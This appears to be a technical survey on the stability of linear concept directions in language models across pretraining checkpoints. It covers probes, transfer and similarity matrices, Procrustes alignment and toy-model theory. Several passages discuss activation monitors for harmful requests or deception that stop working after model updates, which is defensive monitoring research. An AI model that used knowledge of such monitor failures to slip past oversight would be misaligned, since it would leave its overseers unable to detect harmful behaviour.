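# Stability of linear concept directions across pretraining checkpoints and continued pretraining

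## Concept directions, checkpoints and three senses of stability

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. For many concepts, a flat boundary in the space of activations separates most examples that have the concept, such as true statements or harmful requests, from most examples that don't. The vector that points across that boundary is a concept direction. Most studies of concept directions look at finished models, but a finished model is the result of a long training process, and developers often train it further on new data. Researchers who study the stability of concept directions ask when in training a direction takes its final form, whether a classifier fitted at one point in training still works at a later one, and whether training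 on new data rotates the direction.

### A true/false probe, step by step

Most of the models in this literature are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds its output to. This vector has a few hundred coordinates in the smallest models and several thousand in larger ones.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. She writes a few hundred short sentences, half of them true ("Lyon is in France") and half false ("Lyon is in Chile"). She runs each through the model and saves the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token, which is usually chosen because its activation can include information from the whole sentence. Each sentence is now a labelled point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe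 is a linear classifier trained on those points. It computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, and classifies the sentence as true when the score is positive. The vector w is the concept direction, and b sets the threshold.

The simplest way to find w is to take the average activation of the true sentences minus the average of the false ones, which gives the difference-of-means direction. Logistic regression instead chooses the w and b that make the observed labels most probable, so it gives less weight to coordinates where the noise is large. The two methods can produce noticeably different vectors that classify the same sentences about equally well. This makes it harder to tell whether a direction has moved, because a change of fitting method can look like a change in the model.

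Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect it.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran this procedure on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained four kinds of probe on 70% of a set of statements about animals and tested them on the rest. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 on the same architecture with random weights. So the direction came from the model's training rather than from the capacity of the probes.

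They also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones ("Lyon is not in France"). The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though success meant only an AUROC above chance (0.5). "The truth direction" of a model is therefore shorthand for the direction found with a particular set of sentences. A study that changes its sentences between checkpoints cannot separate movement caused by training from movement caused by the new sentences.

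A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text and check whether the output changes as expected.

### The stages of a training run

During training, developers periodically save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A modern run has several stages with different data, so the differences between two checkpoints depend heavily on when in the run each was saved.

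*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data and code. Main pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and similar text. Mid-training then uses 100 billion tokens selected to improve code, mathematics and question answering, including some instructions and written-out reasoning. A long-context stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, trains the model to handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens and completes the base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model by training it first to imitate example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning.

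The first stage uses nearly all the tokens. In Olmo Hybrid, a later model with a similar recipe, it accounts for over 97.5% of the pretraining budget, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)*. A model's performance can still change a lot afterwards. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from LLM360, a project that publishes complete training histories, went through four stages of mid-training. According to LLM360's *K2-V2* model card, its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, rose from 27.8 at the end of main pretraining to 91.4 at the end of mid-training. The score rose even though, according to the K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025), the developers kept the learning rate (the size of each weight update) low and constant in mid-training to keep the run stable. A jump in a benchmark is not evidence that any concept direction moved, but it is a reason not to assume that late checkpoints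 are near copies of each other.

Training can also branch. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 twice in parallel, then merged the two sets of weights before the long-context stage. A direction found at the end of main pretraining therefore has a successor in each run, and the merge combines the two into one. No ordinary training step connects the merged model to either mid-trained model.

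Continued pretraining means further next-token training of a finished base model, usually on a new mix of data. Mid-training is very similar, and some runs change the data mix even more sharply. Tao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal*, trained a model first on 345 billion tokens with about 5% code and then on 927 billion with 63% code. Its benchmark scores dipped slightly at the switch and soon recovered. The checkpoints from before and after the switch are public, so anyone can examine its effect on the model's internal geometry.

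### Which models come with checkpoints

The standard resource is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of sixteen models trained on the same text collection. Each of eight sizes was trained once on the full collection and once on a version without near-duplicates. Every model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Within each version, every size saw the same data in the same order, so differences between sizes can't be due to the data or its order.

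Amber and Crystal are the first two models from LLM360. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, divided Amber's data into 360 equal parts and released 360 checkpoints. All of them can still be downloaded from LLM360's *Amber* model card. Sources give different counts for Crystal. Liu and colleagues give 143, while Tao and colleagues give 136 in their abstract and 152 in their introduction. The current model card, IFM's *CrystalCoder*, names checkpoints by training phase and gives no total.

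Ai2 has released the most checkpoints. *OLMo* (2024), the report on its first models, announced more than 500, at intervals of 1,000 steps. The newest family, Olmicro, dates from 30 November 2026 and has 1,707 checkpoints across five small models and three training stages. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a successor to Pythia.

| Family | Model sizes | Intermediate checkpoints | Spacing |
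|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 for each of 16 models | Doubling up to step 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| Amber (2023) | 6.7 billion | 360 | About 3.5 billion tokens |
| Crystal (2023) | 6.7 billion | 136, 143 or 152 | Named by phase and step |
| OLMo (2024) | 1 and 7 billion | More than 500 | Every 1,000 steps |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | All, no total given | Covers every stage |
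| K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | Several per stage, no total given | Covers pretraining and four mid-training stages |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 over five models | Every 1,000 steps, and every 5,000 in part of the long-context stage |

The totals slightly overstate what is available. Neelectric, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, checked the releases for OLMo 2 7B and found that seven of the expected thousand-step checkpoints appeared to be missing and a handful of early ones were at irregular steps. Four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent and only one fifth use full attention, so a result from Pythia may not carry over to it.

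Leading models are mostly unavailable for this kind of study. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes models whose developers publish the weights (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM) from those whose developers also publish data and code (Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM, Marin), and both from models like Claude and GPT, which outsiders can access only through an interface. Outsiders cannot fit a probe through an interface alone. They can fit one to published weights, but usually at only one point in training, because such weights are only the final product of a long pipeline, a limitation that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and Ai2 (November 2026) both criticize. This practice was already common in 2023, when Liu and colleagues compared fourteen earlier open models and found that seven had released intermediate checkpoints, none of them newer than May of that year.

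So the evidence comes from a skewed sample. Pythia, the most convenient family, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, a twentieth as many as Olmo 3. Ai2 notes that Pythia's largest model scores around chance, which is 25%, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Amber scores barely better, at 28.5%. Sentiment or grammatical number may well be mature in such models, but for a concept that depends on a lot of world knowledge, a late Pythia checkpoint could be a poor guide to a late checkpoint of a current model.

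### Readable, still readable, and the same

People who call a direction "stable" may mean any of three things. The first is decodability, which means that a new probe trained at a given checkpoint can read the concept there. The second is that a frozen probe, one trained at an earlier checkpoint and applied unchanged, can still read the concept at a later one. The third is direction identity, which means that the vectors found at the two checkpoints point the same way. Researchers usually measure this with the cosine of the angle between the vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle).

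Even in two dimensions, a concept direction can be stable in one sense but not another. Suppose true statements are scattered around the point (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.25 in each coordinate. A probe with direction (1, 0) and threshold zero classifies more than 99.99% of statements correctly.

Suppose further training rotates both class means by 60 degrees about the origin. The clouds are as far apart as before, so a refitted probe is just as accurate, although the cosine between the old and new directions has fallen to 0.5. Along the frozen probe's direction, the class means are now at plus and minus 0.5, two standard deviations from the threshold, so the frozen probe still classifies 97.7% of statements correctly. In general, its accuracy after a rotation by θ is Φ(cos θ / 0.25), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.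 Accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply, to 85% at 75 degrees and 50%, or chance, at 90. Beyond 90 degrees the frozen probe does worse than chance because each class mean is on the wrong side of the threshold.

If both clouds instead shift by (1, 0), the true statements centre on (2, 0) and the false ones on (0, 0). The direction does not change, so the cosine is still 1. The frozen probe still ranks the statements almost perfectly, and its AUROC stays the same. But accuracy drops to 75% because half of the false statements now fall on the wrong side of the old threshold.

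| Change between checkpoints | Refitted probe, accuracy | Cosine | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99.99% | 1 | over 99.99% | 1.00 |
| Rotation by 60° | over 99.99% | 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 90° | over 99.99% | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Shift by (1, 0) | over 99.99% | 1 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Noise grows from 0.25 to 1 | 84% | 1 | 84% | 0.92 |

Unlike the rotations, the last row leaves the direction unchanged but makes the concept harder to read. The noise also affects how much accuracy the frozen probe loses under a rotation. With a standard deviation of 1 from the start, the same 60-degree turn lowers its accuracy from 84% to 69%, a loss of fifteen points instead of two. A high frozen-probe score is therefore weak evidence that a direction has not moved, particularly for an easy concept with a wide margin.

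In real activations, the noise is larger in some directions than in others, and two estimates of one direction at the same checkpoint disagree somewhat, which limits how high the cosine between checkpoints can be. A single cosine also cannot distinguish a rotation of the whole activation space from a change in one concept's direction relative to the others. Concepts do stay readable while their directions change in real training runs, however. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, followed learned directions through small Pythia and GPT-2 models and found that they kept drifting after their meanings had settled, and stabilised fully only late in training.

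Which sense of stability matters depends on the application. A company that updates a deployed model while using a probe to detect harmful requests cares first about whether the frozen probe still works. If it fails, the remedy depends on the cause. A modest number of labelled examples is enough to reset the threshold after a pure shift, but a large rotation requires a new direction and therefore a new training set, which is difficult to build for concepts such as deception, where reliable labels are hard to get.

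An auditor who wants to catch a worrying trait early in training first needs the trait to be decodable at an early checkpoint. If the direction then stays the same, she can fit one probe and track its readings for the rest of the run. Otherwise she has to refit the probe as training continues, and each refitted probe will detect whatever separates the examples at that checkpoint, which may not be what the previous one detected.

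It is hard to date when a model learns a concept because there are at least two possible dates. One is the first checkpoint at which a refitted probe succeeds, and another is the first at which the concept's direction matches its final form. The random-weights test by Bao and colleagues does not establish either date for the concept of truth, because it compares only an untrained network with a fully trained one.

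## How drift between checkpoints is measured

Researchers use a fixed set of labelled sentences to compare an earlier and a later checkpoint from the same training run in one of three ways. They fit a new probe at each checkpoint, apply the earlier checkpoint's probe unchanged to the later checkpoint's activations, or map the earlier activation space onto the later one and use that map to transfer the probe. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about drift between the same two checkpoints.

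### Refitting, freezing and aligning

Refitting a probe at each checkpoint measures only how well a concept can be decoded. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a truth probe trained on a million labels fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 0.151 at the end of main pretraining and 0.105 at the end of mid-training. Truth became easier to decode, but we can't tell from these errors whether its direction changed. Refitting also stops detecting change once accuracy nears 100%, so *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a noise-injection test.

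Freezing the probe shows whether an old detector still works. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two finished chat models, compressed or fine-tuned the models, and defined the damage as AUROC after the update minus AUROC before it, on the same held-out examples. During pretraining that subtraction can mislead, because decodability itself usually rises. A frozen probe may score better at t than it did at s and still do much worse than a probe fitted at t. With many checkpoints it helps to write the scores as a transfer matrix:

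T(s, t) = AUROC of the scores w(s)·h, over the activations h at checkpoint t

The diagonal holds each probe's score at its own checkpoint. Duan's measure is T(s, t) − T(s, s), while T(s, t) − T(t, t) compares the probe from s with one refitted at t. The matrix need not be symmetric, since a late probe may score higher on early checkpoints than an early probe does on late ones.

For direction identity, the corresponding object is the similarity matrix, whose entries are cosines:

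C(s, t) = w(s)·w(t) / (‖w(s)‖ ‖w(t)‖)

C and T can give very different results. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) transferred probes between six models from four families. On a set of mathematics problems, the transferred and native directions had a cosine of only about 0.13, yet the transferred probes kept about 95% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC. This can happen because a probe's ranking of the examples depends only on the part of w that lies along directions in which the examples vary. Any other component of w lowers the cosine without changing the ranking.

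The third design adds a map between the two spaces, which researchers usually fit on unlabelled text. Read together, the designs narrow down what happened:

| Refitted probe | Frozen probe | Old probe after alignment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Little drift, or a rotation small enough for the margin to absorb |
| Works | Fails | Works | Shared drift: the whole space moved and took the concept with it |
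| Works | Fails | Fails | Concept-specific drift, or a poor map |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The concept is no longer linearly readable |

Duan's results mostly fit the second row. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, 43% of frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC. Retrained probes recovered most of the loss, and realignment without labels repaired all 111 stale cases in the repair experiment. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the same pattern in small models that continued training. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, and a map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored them. Dingeto also deliberately produced the result in the last row, using a training objective that pulled activations towards a lossy reconstruction of themselves. New probes failed there too, so an alignment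 had nothing to recover.

### Procrustes alignment

The standard map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Let X be a matrix with one row per text, holding the activations at checkpoint s, and let Y hold the activations of the same texts at t. After subtracting each checkpoint's mean, which removes any plain shift, the researcher looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so the squared norm expands to ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY), and only the last term depends on R. Write the singular value decomposition of XᵀY as UΣVᵀ. The trace then equals tr(Σ VᵀRᵀU). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal, so no entry on its diagonal exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when that matrix is the identity. This gives R = UVᵀ. The old direction w(s) becomes Rᵀw(s) in the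 new space.

*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the error that remains after one embedding space is rotated to match another. If the dot products between pairs of texts differ between the two spaces by a mean squared amount of at most δ², the aligned vectors lie within a mean squared distance of √(2D)·δ of their targets, where D is the dimension. So a rotation works when training has preserved these dot products. The bound is a weak guarantee for language models. At 4,096 dimensions, √(2D) is about 90, so for vectors of length 1 the bound is better than a random guess only if δ is below about 0.02.

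Computing the cosine before and after alignment separates the two kinds of drift. If the cosine rises from 0.50 before alignment to 0.95 after, a rotation of the whole space explains nearly all of the change. If it rises only to 0.55, the direction has moved relative to the texts used to fit the alignment map. Those texts should not include the concept's own examples, because a map fitted on them can hide the drift being measured.

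*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, 2026) is the most detailed record of one concept over a modern training run. It follows directions for seven kinds of harmful request through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The similarity matrices looked nearly identical for all seven, which suggests shared drift. But Pace et al. did not fit a map between checkpoints, and they list as an open question whether a single map would account for most of the change.

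More flexible maps can overfit. An unconstrained linear map at 4,096 dimensions has almost 17 million free parameters, while 600 texts supply about 2.5 million numbers to fit. If there are fewer texts than dimensions and their activations are linearly independent, such a map can reproduce Y exactly, even if Y is random noise. A perfect fit on those texts is therefore no evidence that the whole space moved together, and the map can hide real change in a concept. The orthogonal constraint prevents this because a rotation can match the texts exactly only if every dot product between their activations is the same at both checkpoints.

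Having too few texts also makes a fitted rotation less accurate, but in the opposite way. Six hundred centred activations span at most 599 dimensions, so the fit contains no information about the rest of the space. Alpman and Altun report a resulting loss of 10.5% to 30.4%, depending on the task. A reader could mistake this loss for concept-specific drift.

A map that fits held-out activations better can still transfer probes worse. With 20,000 sentences, Alpman and Altun's ridge regression and neural maps explained 58% to 66% of the variance in held-out activations, against 41% for a rotation with a single scale factor. The rotation still transferred probes best. The mapped probe directions had an average cosine of 0.43 with the native ones under rotation and between 0.07 and 0.14 under the more flexible maps. Ridge regression had shrunk the low-variance directions of ordinary prose about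 seven times more than the high-variance ones, and a sizeable part of some probes lay in the low-variance directions. The study compared separate models rather than checkpoints of one run, so the numbers may not carry over to checkpoints, but this mechanism should.

In Dingeto's results, by contrast, a pure rotation recovered only about half of what the frozen probes had lost, and nearly full recovery took a non-orthogonal change in 16 to 64 dimensions. Both findings can be true, because training can stretch a space as well as rotate it, and a map fitted on unrelated prose may miss the stretching that matters for the probes. The drift that remains after Procrustes alignment is therefore not all concept-specific, because it includes any stretching that affects many concepts at once. A reasonable check is to fit one flexible map without labels and test it on probes for several unrelated concepts.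 If it restores all of them, the drift was probably shared.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that a non-orthogonal map transforms steering vectors and probes differently. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes forward through the map from s to t. A probe converts an activation into a score, so it goes back from t to s through the map's transpose. The two rules give the same vector when the map is a rotation, so the difference is easy to miss.

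### Chance and the noise ceiling

A cosine of 0.60 between two checkpoints can be interpreted only by comparing it with the cosines expected for unrelated directions and for an unchanged direction.

The baseline for unrelated directions is the cosine of two random unit vectors, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d in d dimensions. If we rotate the coordinates so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. At 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.10 would seem far too large to be chance.

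That baseline is too low for real activations, because they spread unevenly over the space. If most of the variance lay in 100 dimensions, unrelated directions estimated from the data would have cosines spread by roughly 0.1. It is safer to build the baseline from the model itself, with shuffled labels or unrelated concepts. Pace and colleagues fitted directions to randomly relabelled prompts 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, but single runs strayed far from chance, especially at late checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used unrelated concepts. Probe directions for six kinds of moral content in OLMo-2 1B had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.26, well above the 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

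At the other end is the noise ceiling, the limit that sampling error sets on any cosine between checkpoints. To measure it, a researcher splits the examples at random into two halves, fits a direction on each, and takes the cosine between them, r(s). She does the same at t to get r(t). If each estimate is the true direction plus independent noise, the noise shrinks the cosine between checkpoints by a factor of √(r(s)·r(t)), and dividing by that factor undoes the shrinkage:

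corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(r(s)·r(t))

If the observed cosine is 0.60 and the split-half values are 0.75 and 0.80, the ceiling is √(0.75 × 0.80), or about 0.77, and the corrected cosine is 0.60/0.77, or about 0.77. The correction reduces the apparent turn from 53 degrees to 39, so the direction did move, but noise accounted for more than a quarter of the apparent angle.

The observed cosine in this formula also has to come from half-samples, with the two directions taken from opposite halves. Alpman and Altun's version compares the first half at s with the second half at t, then averages the result with the reverse pairing. If the same sentences produce both directions, their quirks affect both and raise the cosine. If the directions come from the full sample, they are less noisy than those from the halves, and the correction is too large.

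The effect of estimation noise varies widely with the method used to find the direction. In Alpman and Altun's data, difference-of-means directions had split-half cosines between 0.78 and 0.97, while directions that adjusted strongly for covariance had values between 0.08 and 0.18. For the latter, a cosine of 0.15 between checkpoints would be compatible with no drift.

Some researchers resample their data instead of splitting it. Reblitz-Richardson had 32 training pairs per concept and 2,048 dimensions, so many different vectors could fit the same labels.

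The stability test drew 200 bootstrap samples of those pairs, refitted the probe on each, and counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the full-data direction exceeded 0.8. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dropped a random 20% of the examples in each of 20 runs and averaged the cosine over all pairs of runs. Both procedures compare directions fitted to mostly the same data, so they give higher cosines than split halves would. These cosines are useful for ranking methods but should not be used in the correction formula.

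The highest values in a similarity matrix can sometimes serve as a rough ceiling, because they show how closely directions can agree despite estimation noise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a probe direction across stages of Olmo. The directions from the three post-trained versions have cosines of at least 0.998 with each other, while the base model's direction has a cosine with theirs of 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Very noisy estimates would be unlikely to agree as closely as the post-trained ones do, so most of the gap to the base model is probably real.

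### Neighbouring and distant checkpoints

Papers often report the cosine between the concept directions at consecutive checkpoints, but values near 0.99 are compatible with very different amounts of total drift. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a turn of about 8 degrees. If each turn is towards a new random side, the expected cosine with the starting direction shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per interval and is about 0.37 after 100 intervals. If every turn goes the same way, the direction is perpendicular to its starting point after about 11 intervals. If the direction is fixed and the 0.99 reflects only estimation noise, the cosine between the first and last checkpoints is also 0.99.

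Distinguishing steady drift from a reorganisation requires cosines between distant checkpoints, not just neighbouring ones. In the similarity matrix, steady drift appears as a gradual fall away from the diagonal, and a reorganisation appears as blocks. Pace and colleagues found blocks with a gradual fall inside each, though uneven spacing between checkpoints can produce some of this pattern.

### The choice of estimator

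Difference-of-means and logistic directions respond to different changes in the model. Sadeghi and Becker place them on one scale with the formula

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the direction leans away from coordinates with a large spread, and with enough data it approaches the best linear classifier for normally distributed classes with equal covariance. Logistic regression aims at the same direction in that case.

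For example, if Δμ is (1, 1) and both coordinates have a variance of 1, both methods give the direction (1, 1). If training then raises the second coordinate's variance to 4 without changing the means, the difference of means stays at (1, 1), but the covariance-adjusted direction becomes (1, 0.25), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the old one. Both results are correct, because the best direction for telling the classes apart can change even when the class means don't.

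Real gaps are wider. Alpman and Altun found cosines of only 0.34 to 0.52, or angles of about 60 to 70 degrees, between tuned logistic directions and difference-of-means directions on the same data. Retuning the logistic penalty at every checkpoint can also create false drift, because a stronger penalty pulls the vector towards the difference of means. Dropping the penalty doesn't solve this, because the classes are usually perfectly separable when there are more dimensions than examples, and, as Gao and colleagues explain, the unpenalised weights then grow without limit.

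A third option is to take the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, often among the differences between paired examples. Its sign is arbitrary, since v and −v explain the same variance. Two checkpoints with nearly the same axis can therefore show a cosine of −0.98, and a frozen probe can score an AUROC of 0.02 where the opposite sign would give 0.98. Researchers can use the labels to fix the sign, or take absolute cosines, but absolute cosines also hide real reversals. A worse problem arises when two components explain nearly equal variance. A small change can then swap their order, which rotates the first component by 90 degrees even though the space the two components span has hardly changed.

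The difference of means is usually the best default for tracking whether a concept direction stays the same across checkpoints. It has no regularization penalty to tune, its sign follows from the labels, and it is the least noisy of the common choices. Someone who maintains a deployed logistic monitor should still measure the logistic direction, since the monitor can fail if that direction drifts.

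### Layer and token position

Most studies use the same layer at every checkpoint. Pace and colleagues chose layer 15 because it gave the highest AUROC in the final Instruct model, then used it at every earlier checkpoint. This keeps the comparison simple but assumes that the concept is represented at the same depth throughout training.

Results from finished models suggest that measuring drift at one layer may not be enough. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on simple statements about cities from layer 4, but on negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. One direction worked for both only in the middle layers. Probes for arithmetic and for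 statements that required counting became accurate much later in the network.

If training moved this transition a few layers earlier, a researcher measuring only layer 12 would see a direction tied to the sentence's wording replaced by one tied to its truth, and would record a large rotation. The truth direction a few layers higher might not have moved at all. Poulis and colleagues did not study checkpoints, so this is only a possibility, but a study that measures only one layer cannot rule it out.

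Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how far directions turn with depth for 17 concepts in 29 base models. Henry divided each network into zones around the peaks in a concept's separation and compared the difference-of-means directions at the start and end of each zone. The mean absolute cosine was 0.285, while directions from split halves of the data at a single layer agreed at about 0.97. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because Henry measured the 0.97 at the layer with the clearest signal, and directions at the start of a zone are noisier. Noise is still unlikely to explain most of the gap. The cosine also depends on how many layers a zone spans.

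Henry's proposed remedy, reading the concept just after its direction settles, did less well. Removing the direction there suppressed the concept more than removing it at the peak in 69% of cases, but it beat removal at control layers of matched depth in only 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Later layers worked better than the peak whether or not the direction had just settled there.

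Moving to a nearby layer changes the measured direction little inside a block of layers with similar directions, but a lot near the block's edge. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), layers 29 to 59 formed such a block. Their directions had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another and were nearly perpendicular to those from layers 2 to 17. Researchers can avoid relying on a single layer by computing the directions at every layer of every checkpoint, which takes little extra compute because one pass through the model yields the activations at all layers. A researcher who then picks the best layer at each checkpoint should choose it on separate examples, since the highest of many noisy scores is biased upwards.

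Measured drift can also depend on token position. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested authorship probes by moving them between the base and final checkpoints of several models. On the tokens of the text itself, the probes lost an average of at most 0.15 standard deviations of class separation at any depth. At the later position where the model reads out its answer, they transferred only partially, and for one model and dataset hardly at all.

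## Theory and toy models of how a direction forms and moves

Comparing checkpoints can show that a direction moved, but not why it formed or what moved it. Theory partly explains both. The most detailed account is of a truth direction in a one-layer transformer small enough to analyse by hand.

### A truth direction in a one-layer transformer

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the idea that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They found some support for this in a corpus of annotated news articles, where two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected if falsehoods were scattered at random.

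Each training sequence consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the list of attributes.

Suppose a model has memorised every fact and has to predict the second attribute. If it has worked out from the first pair whether the sequence is true, its loss is zero on true sequences and log|A| on false ones, where |A| is the number of attributes. If it ignores the first pair, it has to hedge. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest evenly, which costs an extra −log ρ on true sequences and −log(1 − ρ) on false ones. With many attributes, the average extra cost approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

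H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

Tracking truth can therefore save a model at most one bit per sequence, when ρ = 0.5, and only 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99.

In the version that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse mathematically, attention gives equal weight to all tokens so far, and training changes only the value matrix W, which determines what each token contributes through attention. Every token has a fixed input vector e and a fixed output vector u, all perpendicular to one another. Write g(x) for the correct attribute of subject x. After training, W has roughly this structure, with positive coefficients:

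W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

When all four coefficients are 1, "France" contributes −e(France) + u(Paris) and "Paris" contributes e(France) − u(Paris), so the contributions of a true pair sum to zero. If the attribute is "Tokyo", the sum is −e(France) + u(Paris) + e(Japan) − u(Tokyo), and no terms cancel. With unequal coefficients, the terms of a true pair cancel only partially, but the squared length of the sum is still smaller than for a false pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

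Layer normalisation, which here divides the vector by its length, turns the difference in length into a linear separation. At the attribute token, the residual stream also contains e(y) and a position vector p that is the same in every sequence. If the contributions of the position vectors to attention cancel, the total for a true pair is e(y) + p, with length √2. For a false pair, attention adds half of each of the four leftover terms, which increases the length to √3. After division by the length, the component along p is 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a linear probe along p with a threshold of 0.64 separates them perfectly.

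Without normalisation, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones, whatever the coefficients. The unnormalised vector is the sum of a part that depends only on the subject and a part that depends only on the attribute. The vectors for France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo therefore have the same sum as those for France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris. Any linear score has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so it can't be above the threshold for both true pairs and below it for both false ones.

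The difference in length also affects the prediction. When the vector at the second subject is shorter, normalisation increases the score of the correct second attribute, so the model is more confident after a true pair. After a false pair, the correct attributes of the two subjects get equal scores.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that, in a version without position vectors, gradient descent can build this structure in three large steps. The first step stores the link from each subject to its attribute. The second adds the −e(x) term, which appears only because of normalisation. The third, taken on the loss for the second attribute, adds the terms that cancel what remains of the first pair.

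When they trained all the parameters, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the model again memorised the facts first, within about 1,000 batches, but the linear truth code took much longer to follow. It appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model stopped giving the correct attribute a high probability in false sequences. A higher ρ delayed the code, and at ρ = 1 it never appeared. Their analysis suggests that at ρ = 1 attention learns to ignore the first pair, which makes the cancellation unnecessary. Small transformers with ordinary feed-forward layers, trained on simple factual sentences, also memorised first and separated true from false later.

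The analysis makes strong assumptions: there is one relation, each subject has one correct attribute, false attributes are uniformly random, and both statements in a sequence always have the same truth value. In real text, some false attributes are more likely than others, and there are stylistic cues to truth that the toy data leaves out. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one possible route, and in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, they found no sign that normalisation creates the separation. Truth became readable gradually over many layers, and during training it started to do so before memorisation had levelled off. The toy model is better evidence that next-token training can reward a truth direction than it is of how large models compute one.

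In the analysed model, the truth direction doesn't move after it forms. If all four coefficients grow from 1 to 2, the component along p stays at 0.71 for true pairs and falls from 0.58 to 0.41 for false ones, so the old probe still works with its old threshold. This stability follows from assuming that p is fixed. In the fully trained version the embeddings change too, and the theorems don't establish where the direction ends up.

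### Why concepts become linear at all

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give an account that isn't specific to truth. They describe each next token by a list of binary concepts, such as whether it is royal and whether it is male or female. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The model assigns a vector f to each context and a vector g to each token, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(f·g). A concept such as gender is linear if g(queen) − g(king) is parallel to g(woman) − g(man) and to the difference for every other pair of tokens that differ only in gender.

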